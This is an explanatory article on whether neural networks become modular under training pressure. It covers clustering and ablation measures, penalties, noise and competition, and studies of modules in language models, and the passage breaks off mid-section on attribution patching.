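# Modularity in neural networks and whether pressure for performance produces it

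## What does it mean for a neural network to be modular?

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that do different jobs and can be changed or removed with little effect on the rest. A mechanic can replace a car's radio without touching the brakes, so a car is fairly modular. Animals have separate hearts and livers, and software engineers deliberately keep the parts of a program separate. Artificial neural networks are a less obvious case, because nobody writes their inner workings by hand. A training procedure sets millions or billions of numbers so that the network performs well, and the usual procedure doesn't require different jobs to be kept apart. Researchers disagree about whether pressure to perform well produces modules anyway. A related question is whether competition leads developers who build systems out of parts to optimise those parts separately or together.

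Modularity matters to anyone who wants to understand what a network is doing. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) point out in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* that an analyst can inspect each module of a modular system alone and then combine the findings. But Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, compare modularity to beauty, which people prize but cannot define. Much of the confusion about the term comes from treating several different properties as one, and distinguishing them requires some background on how networks learn.

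### How a network learns

A neural network is a set of simple units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. That function is normally nonlinear, because a network of purely linear units can learn only linear models (*Backpropagation demo*, an online tutorial from UMBC). A standard teaching example, used in 3Blue1Brown's *What is backpropagation really doing?*, is a network that recognises handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 16 neurons each and ten outputs (one per digit). Even this small network has 12,960 weights. The layers between input and output are "hidden" in the sense that nobody specifies what their neurons should stand for.

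Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired output. For each weight, backpropagation calculates how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described backpropagation and reported that hidden units came to represent important features of the task, though no one had specified those features.

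Backpropagation rests on the chain rule of calculus. Take a chain of two parts with one weight each. The front part computes $h = wx$, the back part computes $y = vh$, and the loss is $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-t)^2$, where $t$ is the target. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = (y-t)\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (y-t)\,v\,x.$$

The slope for the front part's weight $w$ depends on the back part's weight $v$. With $x=1$, $w=1$, $v=2$ and $t=3$, the output is 2 and the slopes are −1 for $v$ and −2 for $w$. A step of size 0.1 moves $v$ to 2.1 and $w$ to 1.2, and the output rises to 2.52. The change in $w$ suits this particular back part; if $v$ had been negative, $w would have decreased. A deep network repeats the multiplication layer by layer, so training uses the error at the output to adjust every part. This is joint training, also called end-to-end training, and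 Duan and Príncipe (2021), in *Training Deep Architectures Without End-to-End Backpropagation*, call it the de facto standard for deep networks.

When parts are trained separately, each gets its own training signal and no error passes back from the others. Within a single network, this is usually done with a stop-gradient, which lets a value through on the way forward but blocks the slope on the way back. If we put a stop-gradient between $h$ and the back part in the example, $v$ still moves to 2.1, but $w$ stays at 1 because $h$ is treated as a constant when the slopes are calculated. *Learning without Global Backpropagation via Synergistic Information Distillation* (2025) decouples its modules in the same way.

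The front part then learns nothing unless it has its own loss. *SOLO* (2026) describes a common arrangement called local learning. Each module takes the previous module's output through a stop-gradient and feeds its own output to a small auxiliary head, which predicts the final answer. The module learns from the error in that prediction, and the developer discards the heads after training. Later modules still adapt to the outputs of earlier ones, but not the reverse.

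Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers with the same design. In each layer's attention stage, each position in the text gathers information from other positions, in amounts that depend on the text's content. In the feed-forward stage, a small network processes each position separately. Each stage adds its result to the position's vector, so all the layers read from and write to a shared channel. At the end, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is low if the actual next token had a high probability.

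### Four questions about parts

People may call a system modular in any of four senses. Architectural modularity means that the designers built in distinct parts before training. Structural modularity means that the connections fall into groups, strong within each group and weak between groups. Functional modularity means that different jobs depend on different parts. In the fourth sense, each part has its own training signal.

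A developer can learn a network's architecture and training signals from its design. They have to measure clustering and the division of labour in the finished network, unless the design determines them. Modules that arise during training without being built in are called emergent. A network's modularity can also vary with scale, since a module may contain smaller modules.

Modularity means very different things in different systems. In a traditional self-driving pipeline, one program detects objects, another predicts how they will move, and another plans the car's path. A mixture-of-experts model is typically a transformer in which some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

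| System | Distinct parts by design? | Clustered connections? | Different jobs for different parts? | Own training signal for each part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional driving pipeline | Yes | Yes: the parts meet only at narrow interfaces, such as a list of objects | Yes, by assignment | Usually yes |
| Mixture-of-experts model | Yes: experts and router | Partly: experts in a layer have no direct links, but share inputs and outputs | Unknown until someone tests it | No: one final error, often with a term that spreads the load |
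| Ordinary transformer | Only repeated layers, with no assigned subject or skill | Unknown until someone measures it | Unknown until someone tests it | No |
| Language model with a search engine | Yes | Yes: only queries and results pass between them | Yes | Usually yes: the model's error does not adjust the search engine |

In the mixture-of-experts row, the parts are distinct but share a single training signal. The opposite combination is also possible. Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019), in *Putting An End to End-to-End*, split one deep network into a stack of modules with no gradient between them and trained each module to preserve as much information about its input as it could. Each module had its own signal, but all had the same kind of objective and none was assigned a distinct job. So evidence about how a system's parts are trained cannot settle whether they specialise, or vice versa.

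### Measuring the connections

The obvious way to look for structural modules is to divide the network into groups so that as few connections as possible run between them. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains why this fails. Putting every node in one group leaves no connections between groups at all, which is a perfect score and tells nobody anything. Forbid that answer and the best division will often cut off a single node. Newman's remedy is to ask whether fewer connections run between the groups than chance would produce. *Network Community Detection* (2017), a survey of such methods, gives the resulting measure, $Q$, for any number of groups:

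$$Q = \sum_{g}\left(\frac{e_g}{m} - \frac{d_g^2}{4m^2}\right)$$

The sum runs over the groups, $m$ is the number of links in the network, and $e_g$ is the number of links inside group $g$. $d_g$ is the number of link ends at the group's nodes, so a link inside the group counts twice. The first term is the share of all links that lie inside the group. The second is the share we would expect to lie there if links were placed at random while each node kept its number of links.

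In a network of two triangles joined by a single link, treating each triangle as a group puts six of the seven links inside groups. Half of the links would be expected there by chance, so $Q = 6/7 - 1/2$, or about 0.36. With all six nodes in one group, $Q$ is 0. Newman tested his method on the friendships in a karate club at a US university, which later split after a dispute, and it recovered the two factions exactly.

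A neural network has weights where a friendship network has links, so researchers must first decide how to turn it into a graph. Filan and colleagues make each neuron a node and use the absolute size of a weight as the strength of the link. They score a division into groups $X_1, \ldots, X_k$ by its normalised cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

The numerator is the total weight of the links between group $i$ and everything outside it. The denominator adds up the total link weight of each neuron in the group. A low value means strong clustering.

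An algorithm that searches for the best grouping will find clusters even in a random network, so a raw clustering score is little evidence of modularity. Filan and colleagues therefore made 50 copies of a trained network, shuffled the weights within each layer of each copy, and checked whether the original clustered better than the copies. If it does, the distribution of weights within each layer cannot by itself explain the difference.

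Weights are an imperfect measure of what passes between neurons. A large weight matters little if the neuron feeding it is almost always inactive, and the effects of two large weights can cancel out. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) builds its graph from the similarity between units rather than from weights. It also warns that modularity in graph theory differs in important ways from what engineers mean by a functionally modular system.

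### Measuring the jobs

To find out what a part does, researchers disable it and see what gets worse. This is called ablation, and a common variant replaces the part's activity with its average. A single ablation is weak evidence. If disabling part A harms task A but not task B, task A may just be harder, so that any damage would affect it first. Researchers can rule out this explanation with a double dissociation, in which disabling part A harms task A but not task B, and disabling part B does the reverse. A difference in difficulty cannot account for both results. Neuropsychologists developed the test for patients with brain injuries.

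Even a double dissociation can mislead about how a network is divided. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, damaged an artificial network that read words by way of their meanings. Damage in one place mostly hurt abstract words and damage in another mostly hurt concrete words, though the network had no module for either. *Commentary on Thomas*, a later note on the same debate, explains that this can happen when a single system handles both kinds of item but the two kinds differ on average in some property, such as how many features of meaning a word has, and so depend on different parts to different degrees. Plaut's network did have distinct sets of connections doing different work, but it would be a mistake to infer from the pattern of damage that one set was for abstract words and the other for concrete words.

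Structural and functional modularity can also part ways, as Béna and Goodman showed in 2021 with a network small enough to control completely. They built two sub-networks of 100 neurons each, densely connected inside, and showed each one its own handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the two digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. Each side therefore needed to tell the other only a single bit, odd or even. The experimenters varied $p$, the fraction of possible connections between the two sides that existed. For this design

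$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p},$$

which can reach at most 0.5. After training they tested how much better each side handled its own digit than the other side's. By two of their three measures, specialisation began to rise only once $Q$ passed 0.49, which means that fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections were in place. By the other measure it rose earlier but stayed modest until about 0.4. At $Q = 0.35$, a value that most people would call highly modular, the two sides showed little or no specialisation.

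*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), a follow-up, used smaller modules of 25 neurons and added an ablation test. Specialisation was still weak at $Q$ above 0.4. These are toy networks, so the results can't be used to estimate specialisation in a large language model. But they show that clustered connections don't imply separate jobs, at least when the clustering is only moderate.

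Philosophers of mind have asked more of a module than either measure captures. Jerry Fodor's book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) lists nine marks of a mental module, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) discusses one by one. The most important is informational encapsulation, which means that a module can use only its inputs and its own store of information while it works. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with different arrowheads still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because the knowledge that they are equal does not reach the visual system.

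A weaker notion of modularity suits neural networks better. It requires a module to have an identifiable job and depend only weakly on the other parts, but allows it to take in information from anywhere. Every layer of a transformer reads the shared channel, so Fodor's requirement would rule out most candidates before anyone had tested them. Another of his marks of modularity, dissociability, applies easily to neural networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a system dissociable if damage can disable it with little or no effect on other systems, and ablation tests for this.

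### Two networks that compute the same thing

A very small network shows why performance alone may leave the matter open. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, two linear hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and two targets, $y_1 = 2x_1$ and $y_2 = 3x_2$. In the modular solution each hidden unit carries one input:

$$h_1 = x_1, \quad h_2 = x_2, \quad y_1 = 2h_1, \quad y_2 = 3h_2.$$

The mixed solution rotates the hidden layer by 45 degrees, and the output weights undo the rotation:

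$$h_1 = \frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}, \quad h_2 = \frac{x_2-x_1}{\sqrt2}, \quad y_1 = \sqrt2\,(h_1-h_2), \quad y_2 = \frac{3}{\sqrt2}(h_1+h_2).$$

Substitute the hidden units into the outputs and the mixed network also gives $2x_1$ and $3x_2$. No test of inputs and outputs can tell the two apart. Ablation can:

| | Modular network | Mixed network |
|---|---|---|
| Remove $h_1$ | $y_1 = 0$, $\;y_2 = 3x_2$ | $y_1 = x_1 - x_2$, $\;y_2 = 1.5(x_2 - x_1)$ |
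| Remove $h_2$ | $y_1 = 2x_1$, $\;y_2 = 0$ | $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$, $\;y_2 = 1.5(x_1 + x_2)$ |

The modular network shows a clean double dissociation, whereas in the mixed network either removal spoils both outputs. Mixing changes how the error is divided between the outputs, but not the average total. If the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared errors from the two removals add up to 13 on average in both networks.

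The structural measure agrees with the functional one here. If we use the absolute weights as link strengths, the modular network splits into two unconnected halves and has a $Q$ of about 0.49, while no division of the mixed network has a $Q$ above zero.

The mixed network still separates its two jobs in another sense. Replacing both hidden units with their average makes $h_1 - h_2$ zero and leaves $h_1 + h_2$ unchanged, so $y_1$ drops to 0 and $y_2$ stays the same. Each job has its own direction in the hidden layer's activity, and each direction is spread over both neurons. A set of such directions spans a subspace, and a researcher who ablates single neurons will miss modules of this kind.

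The loss is zero at every angle of rotation, but each hidden unit carries a single input only at multiples of 90 degrees. Once gradient descent reaches one of these solutions, the gradient is also zero, so training stops there even if the solution is not modular.

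## What pushes an optimised system toward modules, and what pushes against them?

In the two-input network, the modular solution and the mixed one both bring the loss to zero, so the loss alone doesn't favour modules. There are also far more mixed solutions than modular ones. Rotation is one way to mix the hidden units, but any linear mixing works if the output weights can undo it. Four numbers define such a mixing, one for each connection between an input and a hidden unit, and a modular solution needs two of them to be exactly zero. With ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten separate jobs, there are 100 of these numbers, and 90 must be zero. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) describes modular solutions as "vanishing subspaces in the space of possible solutions".

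Training isn't equally likely to reach every solution, though, so even a weak bias toward modules from something other than the loss could be enough to produce them. Biologists were looking for such a bias long before anyone trained large language models, because animals and cells have many modules that nobody designed.

### Penalties on the weights

Developers often add a penalty on large weights to the loss. The usual choice is the sum of the squared weights, known as the L2 penalty or weight decay. The L1 penalty uses the sum of their absolute values instead. For the two solutions to the two-input problem, the penalties come out as follows:

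| | Modular network | Mixed network |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes of the first-layer weights | 1, 1 | 0.71 four times |
| Sizes of the output weights | 2, 3 | 1.41 twice, 2.12 twice |
| Sum of squares | 15 | 15 |
| Sum of absolute values | 7 | 9.9 |
| Number of connections | 4 | 8 |

Rotating the hidden layer by any angle $\theta$ splits each weight $w$ of the modular network into two, of sizes $|w\cos\theta|$ and $|w\sin\theta|$. Their squares always add up to $w^2$, so the squared penalty is the same for every rotation. Their absolute values add up to $|w|(|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|)$, which equals $|w|$ at multiples of 90 degrees, where the network is modular, and is larger at every other angle.

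A nonlinearity can also favour the modular network over the mixed one. A common one, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose both hidden units apply it and the targets become $y_1 = 2\max(0, x_1)$ and $y_2 = 3\max(0, x_2)$. The modular network still gets every answer right. In the mixed network, the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ produces hidden activities of 0.71 and 0, and the outputs are 1 and 1.5 when they should be 2 and 0. The output weights can no longer undo the mixing, because the ReLU acts on each hidden unit separately before those weights are applied.

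Larger networks can use spare neurons and layers to mix signals and then separate them, so a nonlinearity doesn't guarantee modules. Qian and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons on four unrelated nonlinear functions, each with its own input and output. The neurons used a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers to a tenth of their size instead of setting them to zero. The network learned a mixed solution with or without an L2 penalty.

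The L1 penalty doesn't guarantee modules either. In a simpler test with one linear hidden layer of 32 neurons, Qian and colleagues found that it left few connections, but these did not form modules. The calculation above compares only rotated versions of a single solution, and a network with eight times as many hidden units as jobs has many others.

### Changing goals and costly connections

Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, proposed that modules arise when goals change but each new goal combines the same sub-tasks differently. In one experiment, small networks received a grid of pixels four wide and two high and had to recognise certain patterns in its left and right halves. A genetic algorithm evolved the networks by repeatedly copying the best ones and making random changes to the copies. When the goal was always to output whether both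 halves contained a pattern, the networks did not become modular. When the goal alternated every few rounds between "left and right" and "left or right", they evolved one module for each half and a small final part that combined the two answers.

When the goal switches, a modular network needs to change only its final part, while a non-modular one may have to change almost all of its weights. If the final part holds a tenth of the weights, the search for a new solution has a tenth as many dimensions.

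However, alternating between the same two goals many times could also favour a non-modular network that happens to be good at that one switch. The result may also be fragile, because at least one later attempt to repeat the neural-network experiment, with a simpler rule for choosing which networks reproduce, found no modules under fixed or alternating goals.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, used nearly the same task but kept the goal fixed and penalised connections. Only the networks evolved with the penalty were modular. When the experimenters then switched the goal once, from "and" to "or", the modular networks adapted faster. So modularity helped the networks cope with change, as Kashtan and Alon had supposed, but the penalty on connections had produced it.

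Connection costs are realistic for brains, which have to build every synapse and supply it with energy. Béna and Goodman cite evidence that brains come close to minimising the total length of their wiring. They also point out that brains keep some long-range connections that take a lot of material and energy, presumably because the benefits outweigh this.

In the two-input example, a penalty on each connection would favour the modular network, because it has four connections and the non-modular network has eight. Gradient descent can't follow a count of connections because the count has no slope, but the L1 penalty has a slope and a similar effect. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) tested this penalty on networks with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons. Each network received two seven-bit binary numbers,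 $a$ and $b$, and had to compute $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$ at once.

To find which weights each task relied on, Shi and colleagues set the weights to zero one at a time and recorded how much each output changed. For each task, they then kept only the most important weights, at most a quarter of those in each layer, and removed the rest. Networks trained with the L1 penalty largely kept their performance on the chosen task but did worse on the others. Networks trained without the penalty did not fully keep their performance even on the chosen task.

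They also scored each layer from 0 to 1 by how much the importance of its weights was concentrated on single tasks. After 5,000 rounds of training without a penalty, the median scores for the three hidden layers were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28. With a strong L1 penalty, the third layer's score rose to 0.88, the second layer's reached an intermediate level, and the first layer stayed fairly unspecialised. An L2 penalty of the same nominal strength produced larger and less specialised sets of weights, as expected from the calculation.

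Shi and colleagues could also recombine the parts without retraining. They fed the output of the weights for addition into the weights for multiplication to compute $a(a+b)$. At the stronger penalty settings, the combination was at least as accurate on that task as the original network.

This is better evidence of functional modules than a clustering score would be, but the set-up favoured modules. The experimenters defined the five tasks in advance and gave each its own block of outputs, so the last layers fed into an output that was already divided. In a language model, every skill shares the same output. Shi and colleagues found similar task-specific sets of weights in a tiny transformer, but it learned the same five tasks with the same separate outputs.

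More pressure to perform well on one task did not reliably isolate it from the others. Shi and colleagues made one of five tasks count five times as much in the loss. When that task was $ab$ or $a(a+b)$, accuracy improved on all five. When it was $a^2$ or $b^2$, accuracy improved on that task but fell on the others on average. The networks were more specialised in the cases where every task improved.

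### Noise

Real neurons are noisy, and the noise usually grows with their activity. Qian and colleagues added several kinds of noise to their four-function network. They gave a hidden unit with activity $h_j$ noise with variance $\sigma^2|h_j|^\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives noise of a fixed size, $\alpha = 1$ gives Poisson-like noise, whose variance is proportional to the activity, and $\alpha = 2$ gives noise whose typical size is proportional to the activity.

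With fixed noise the network stayed mixed. With either of the other kinds, its neurons separated into four clusters, one for each function.

The two-input example shows why the kind of noise matters. Noise in a hidden unit reaches the outputs through that unit's outgoing weights, so for a single hidden layer the average extra squared error is

$$\Delta L = \sigma^2 \sum_{j} |h_j|^{\alpha} \sum_{k} W_{kj}^2,$$

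where $W_{kj}$ is the weight from hidden unit $j$ to output $k$. With fixed noise, the activities drop out and only the squared output weights remain, which is again a penalty that rotation does not affect. Now suppose that in every example one input is 1 and the other is 0, and that each is active half of the time. In units of $\sigma^2$, the average extra error in the linear network is:

| Noise | Modular network | Mixed network |
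|---|---|---|
| Fixed ($\alpha = 0$) | 13 | 13 |
| Poisson-like ($\alpha = 1$) | 6.5 | 9.2 |
| Proportional ($\alpha = 2$) | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Poisson-like noise favours the modular network here because mixing increases the total noise variance. Mixing spreads one active signal over two units, each with 0.71 of the original activity, so their noise variances add up to 1.41 times that of a single unit carrying the whole signal. This advantage disappears if both inputs vary at once as independent normal variables, because the mixed units then have the same spread of activity as the modular ones.

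Proportional noise produces no preference for modules in a linear network. Qian and colleagues confirmed this by experiment, finding that a linear network with such noise ended up densely connected. Modules appeared only when they combined the noise with a nonlinearity, and the ReLU worked better than functions that level off for large inputs. They could not derive an exact formula for the nonlinear case, so their claim about it rests mainly on simulations.

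They also trained without noise, using the expression for the extra error as a penalty, and again got four clusters. Penalising activity alone also produced modules, but left some neurons permanently inactive. Dropout, which silences randomly chosen neurons during training, led to modular connections too when each neuron had a 5% chance of being silenced. The variance of the noise it adds grows with the square of the activity, as does the variance of proportional noise.

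Stronger noise makes the network more modular but worse at fitting its functions. Qian and colleagues ran their main experiments near the point where these two effects balanced. In this case, modules help the network withstand noise, which still lowers its performance.

The bigger obstacle is data. To learn that output 1 depends only on input 1, a network needs examples in which the other inputs change and output 1 does not. Qian and colleagues reason that it needs several examples close enough together for their differences to reveal the local slopes. If a task has $D$ inputs, each with range $L$, and examples must lie within a distance $\Delta x$ of each other, the number required is roughly

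$$N \sim \beta D \left(\frac{L}{\Delta x}\right)^{D},$$

where $\beta$ is a factor above 1 that allows for error. If each range had to be divided into five intervals, four inputs would give 625 small regions to cover and eight inputs would give about 390,000. In experiments with the penalty in place of noise, the number of examples needed before modules appeared did grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The estimate assumes a learner with no prior information about how the task divides. A learner that already knew the division could treat it as $D$ separate one-input problems and would need vastly fewer examples.

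Once modules exist, they can help a network generalise to new combinations of inputs. Qian and colleagues built networks in which two inputs passed through separate modules before they met, and trained them only on cases where both inputs had the same sign. These networks usually did nearly as well on cases with opposite signs, while fully connected networks did much worse. In two or three runs out of 20, though, the modular network learned a different function that fitted the training data but failed elsewhere. The training loss doesn't include performance on unseen combinations, so this advantage creates no direct pressure for modules during training. Evolution differs in this respect because animals face new conditions all the time.

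### Competition between groups of neurons

A more direct approach is to make parts of a network compete to process each input. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a layer of an image classifier into four groups of neurons. For each image, only the group with the strongest response stayed active, so the classification error adjusted only that group's part of the layer. They also added two terms to the loss, neither of which used the image labels. One rewarded a clear winner for each image, and the other rewarded equal use of the groups across many images.

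On a set of 100 image categories, the network scored 57.8%, against 58.8% for an ordinary network. Rossigneux and Haroun also measured the mutual information between the winning group and the image's category, which is zero if the two are unrelated and can reach about 1.39 with four groups. It rose from 0.04 in the ordinary network to 0.65, and related categories tended to share a group. They also trained a network with a penalty that pulled its weights into clusters, but its mutual information was only 0.05, so clustering the weights again failed to produce a division of labour.

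The ablation results are less clear-cut. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each category to the group it activated most often, disabled each group in turn, and compared the loss of accuracy on that group's categories with the loss on all others. In the second hidden layer, the difference was 11.0 percentage points for the competitive network and 10.6 for the ordinary network divided into the same number of groups. By this test, competition added almost nothing in that layer. In the third layer, the difference was 18.2 points against 6.8, so competition had a real effect there. The rise in mutual information therefore overstates how much the groups' functions had separated.

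Competition also needs the rule about equal use. Without it, a group that starts slightly ahead receives more images, so it gets more training and pulls further ahead. Béna and Goodman saw something similar in their two-digit task. When each module had its own output and the more confident output was used as the answer, one module often came to dominate, and specialisation was lower than when both modules fed a shared output.

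Rossigneux and Haroun also ran a version in which all four groups stayed active during training while the two extra terms still encouraged one group to respond most strongly. The groups came to respond to different categories, so their activity alone made them look specialised. Groups trained to work alone could do so, but in this version accuracy fell when only the strongest group was left on, because each group had learned to rely on the others.

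Parts trained to work alone can also perform worse together. When Rossigneux and Haroun applied competition in the last two hidden layers, the network scored 59.4% with one active group per layer, as in training, and 36.2% with all groups active. A specialised part is not necessarily independent, and whether it can be used alone depends on whether it had to work alone in training.

Layer depth mattered much as it had for Shi and colleagues. Competition lowered accuracy when it was in the first of the three hidden layers, but only slightly or not at all when it was in the second or third. Early layers seem to extract features useful for many categories, so dividing these layers prevents the categories from sharing those features.

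### When separation does not produce specialists

The groups in these experiments had fixed boundaries, as did Béna and Goodman's two sub-networks, which specialised little unless the connections between them were extremely sparse. One reason is that the task requires only a single bit to pass between the modules, but at $Q = 0.4$, two modules of 25 neurons still have about 69 connections in each direction. The spare connections can carry enough information about each digit for both modules to process both digits.

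Béna and Goodman varied three other conditions in their 2025 study. The first was how closely the two digits were related. When the digits were often the same, knowing one revealed a lot about the other, and specialisation disappeared. Specialisation was stronger when the two modules received letters from different parts of the alphabet.

The second factor was scarcity. Fewer neurons in each module or fewer connections between modules led to more specialisation. When both modules saw both digits, module size mattered most, and the modules specialised when neither had enough neurons to recognise both digits alone.

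The third factor was the network's layout. Separate inputs encouraged specialisation, as did a narrow layer of five neurons between the modules and the output. The finding that abundant resources weaken specialisation is more likely to apply to other systems than the exact thresholds are, because it doesn't depend on the particular task. If a part can do everything, optimising for performance doesn't push it to specialise.

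### When training cannot reach the modular solution

In the cases so far, the modular solution has mostly been as good as the mixed ones, and the difficulty has been how to favour it. Training can also miss a modular solution that performs better. *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?* (Tosh, 2016) followed up an earlier comparison by Tosh and McNally of networks with fixed wiring. The modular design had done worse than one of two non-modular designs in networks of 25 neurons, but better than both in networks of 145. If efficiency drives modularity, large networks that can change their wiring should end up modular.

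Tosh's main networks had 96 inputs in twelve streams of eight, with 48 hidden neurons and one output. They had to respond to 100 input patterns and ignore 156 others. A genetic algorithm kept the best 10 of 50 networks in each generation, made five copies of each, and changed the copies' weights slightly. Every connection between the inputs and the hidden layer also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching on or off. After 10,000 generations, about half of the 4,608 possible connections were on, and they were no more clustered than connections placed at random. The networks had stopped at a poor solution that small changes could not improve, and they performed worse than networks with fixed wiring.

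Tosh then varied the experiment to see whether some detail of the set-up was responsible. He tried smaller and larger networks, a different task, weaker and stronger mutation, networks that started with no connections, and a rule that lost connections could never return. He also let the weights adapt for hundreds of generations between changes to the wiring. None of these runs produced modules. He acknowledges that the search was not exhaustive, so a different procedure might still produce them.

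Growing a network by copying modules did look viable. Tosh trained a small network with eight inputs and four hidden neurons, then copied it with its weights and gave the copy a new stream of inputs. He repeated the doubling until there were 16 modules. Performance fell after each doubling and then recovered, generally to a higher level than before, though recovery took longer as the network grew. The copied weights were useful in the new modules from the start. The experiment shows that a system can grow out of parts that already work without a lasting loss of performance, which gradual changes to the wiring did not achieve. It can't show that selection prefers modules, because copying produces them by construction.

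It's unclear how much of this applies to modern training. A genetic algorithm makes random changes and keeps those that improve performance, whereas gradient descent calculates how to adjust every weight at once and may keep improving where Tosh's networks stopped. But like a genetic algorithm, gradient descent moves in small steps and can settle on a mixed solution when a modular one exists.

### Which pressures act on a language model?

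Experimenters introduced most of these pressures deliberately. Ordinary training of a large language model contains some of them, often in a weaker form:

| Pressure | In the experiments | In ordinary training of a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | Used for comparison; produced no modules | Usually present |
| L1 penalty or cost per connection | Added | Usually absent |
| Nonlinearity applied neuron by neuron | Present; not enough alone | Present in the feed-forward stages |
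| Goals that change in a modular way | Two goals in alternation | Many tasks, but mixed together throughout training |
| Noise that grows with activity | Added | Present if developers use dropout, which many leave out |
| Competition between groups | Added | Absent, except in mixture-of-experts models |
| Scarce neurons or connections | Set by the experimenters | Present in some form, since the model has far more to learn than it can store |
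| Growth by copying working parts | Added | Usually absent, since the network has its full size from the start |

So the penalty that developers commonly use does not favour modules in the linear example and produced none in the nonlinear tests. Ordinary hardware has no close counterpart to a penalty on the number of connections, because a scattered zero weight usually takes as much memory and computation as any other weight. The noise-free networks of Qian and colleagues stayed mixed even though they had nonlinearities, which make individual neurons special.

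The effects of task variety and neuron scarcity are harder to judge. A language model learns many skills, and interference between them might favour separate modules. But predicting text rewards sharing whenever two skills need the same knowledge, and the tasks don't alternate as they did in Kashtan and Alon's experiment. Scarcity could also either encourage or discourage modules. Béna and Goodman's small modules specialised because neither could do both jobs, but a model with more skills than neurons may have to use the same neurons for several skills.

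## Do ordinary networks become modular without being built that way?

Ordinary networks seem to become modular to some extent, though this depends on what counts as a module. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six language models whose designers had not assigned jobs to any of their parts. They found that language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning relied on largely different neurons. Earlier research on smaller networks gave mixed results, partly because teams looked for different kinds of module.

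### Earlier results from small networks

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports a test of whether the weights of small image classifiers form clusters after pruning, which deletes some of the weights. Each network was compared with 320 shuffled copies of itself. Every network trained on pictures of clothing clustered better than all its copies, as did two-thirds of those trained on handwritten digits, but only one in ten of those trained on small colour photographs. The trained networks were still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Pruning also adds a pressure that can favour modules, because it removes connections. Filan and colleagues later included networks trained without pruning. Béna and Goodman's two-digit networks showed that clustered weights are weak evidence of separate jobs.

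Other researchers looked for the parts of a network that do particular jobs. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, used learned weight masks. They froze a trained network, gave each weight an on-off switch, and trained the switches to keep only the weights needed for a chosen job. Comparing the masks for two jobs shows which weights they share. Lepori and colleagues (2023), in *Break It Down*, used pruning to test whether networks break a complex task into subroutines. In both vision and language models, they often found that they could disable the subnetwork for one subroutine while the other subnetworks kept working.

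Dobs and colleagues (2022) asked why the human brain processes faces and objects in different places. *A tale of two lexica* recounts that they trained two networks of the same design, one on faces and one on objects, and that each did worse at the other's task. Features that suit one task evidently don't suit the other, so separating them should help a network that must do both. According to Han and colleagues, image networks trained on both tasks did split into two subnetworks, though nothing explicitly required the split.

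Yang and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks, which take their own earlier state as input, on 20 short tasks like those psychologists give to people and animals. Some of these networks developed groups of neurons that each served a particular task, but those with a different nonlinearity did not. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) later re-examined this second kind of network in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*.

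A network may also have modules that are smaller than a task. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) studied recurrent networks that had learned many tasks. According to *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, these networks reused the same motifs, or patterns of activity over time, in several tasks. A researcher who compared only whole tasks would see a lot of overlap and might wrongly conclude that the network had no modules.

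### How attribution patching finds a task's neurons

Han and colleagues looked for the neurons that matter most for each of 46 tasks. The tasks fall into four domains, which they chose because neuroscientists have found a separate brain network for each. Eight tasks test language, including grammar and word meanings. Twenty test formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine test physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats, and nine test social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition.

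Every task consists of minimal pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ in one relevant detail and therefore need different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". If a neuron's activity differs between the two prompts, the neuron must be responding in some way to that detail.

But the neuron may have no effect on the answer. The direct way to check is to run the model on one prompt, give the neuron the activity it had on the other, and see whether the answer changes. The models in the study have between 1.3 million and 2.5 million feed-forward neurons each, so testing them one by one on thousands of prompts would take far too long. Attribution patching estimates the effect for all of them at once:

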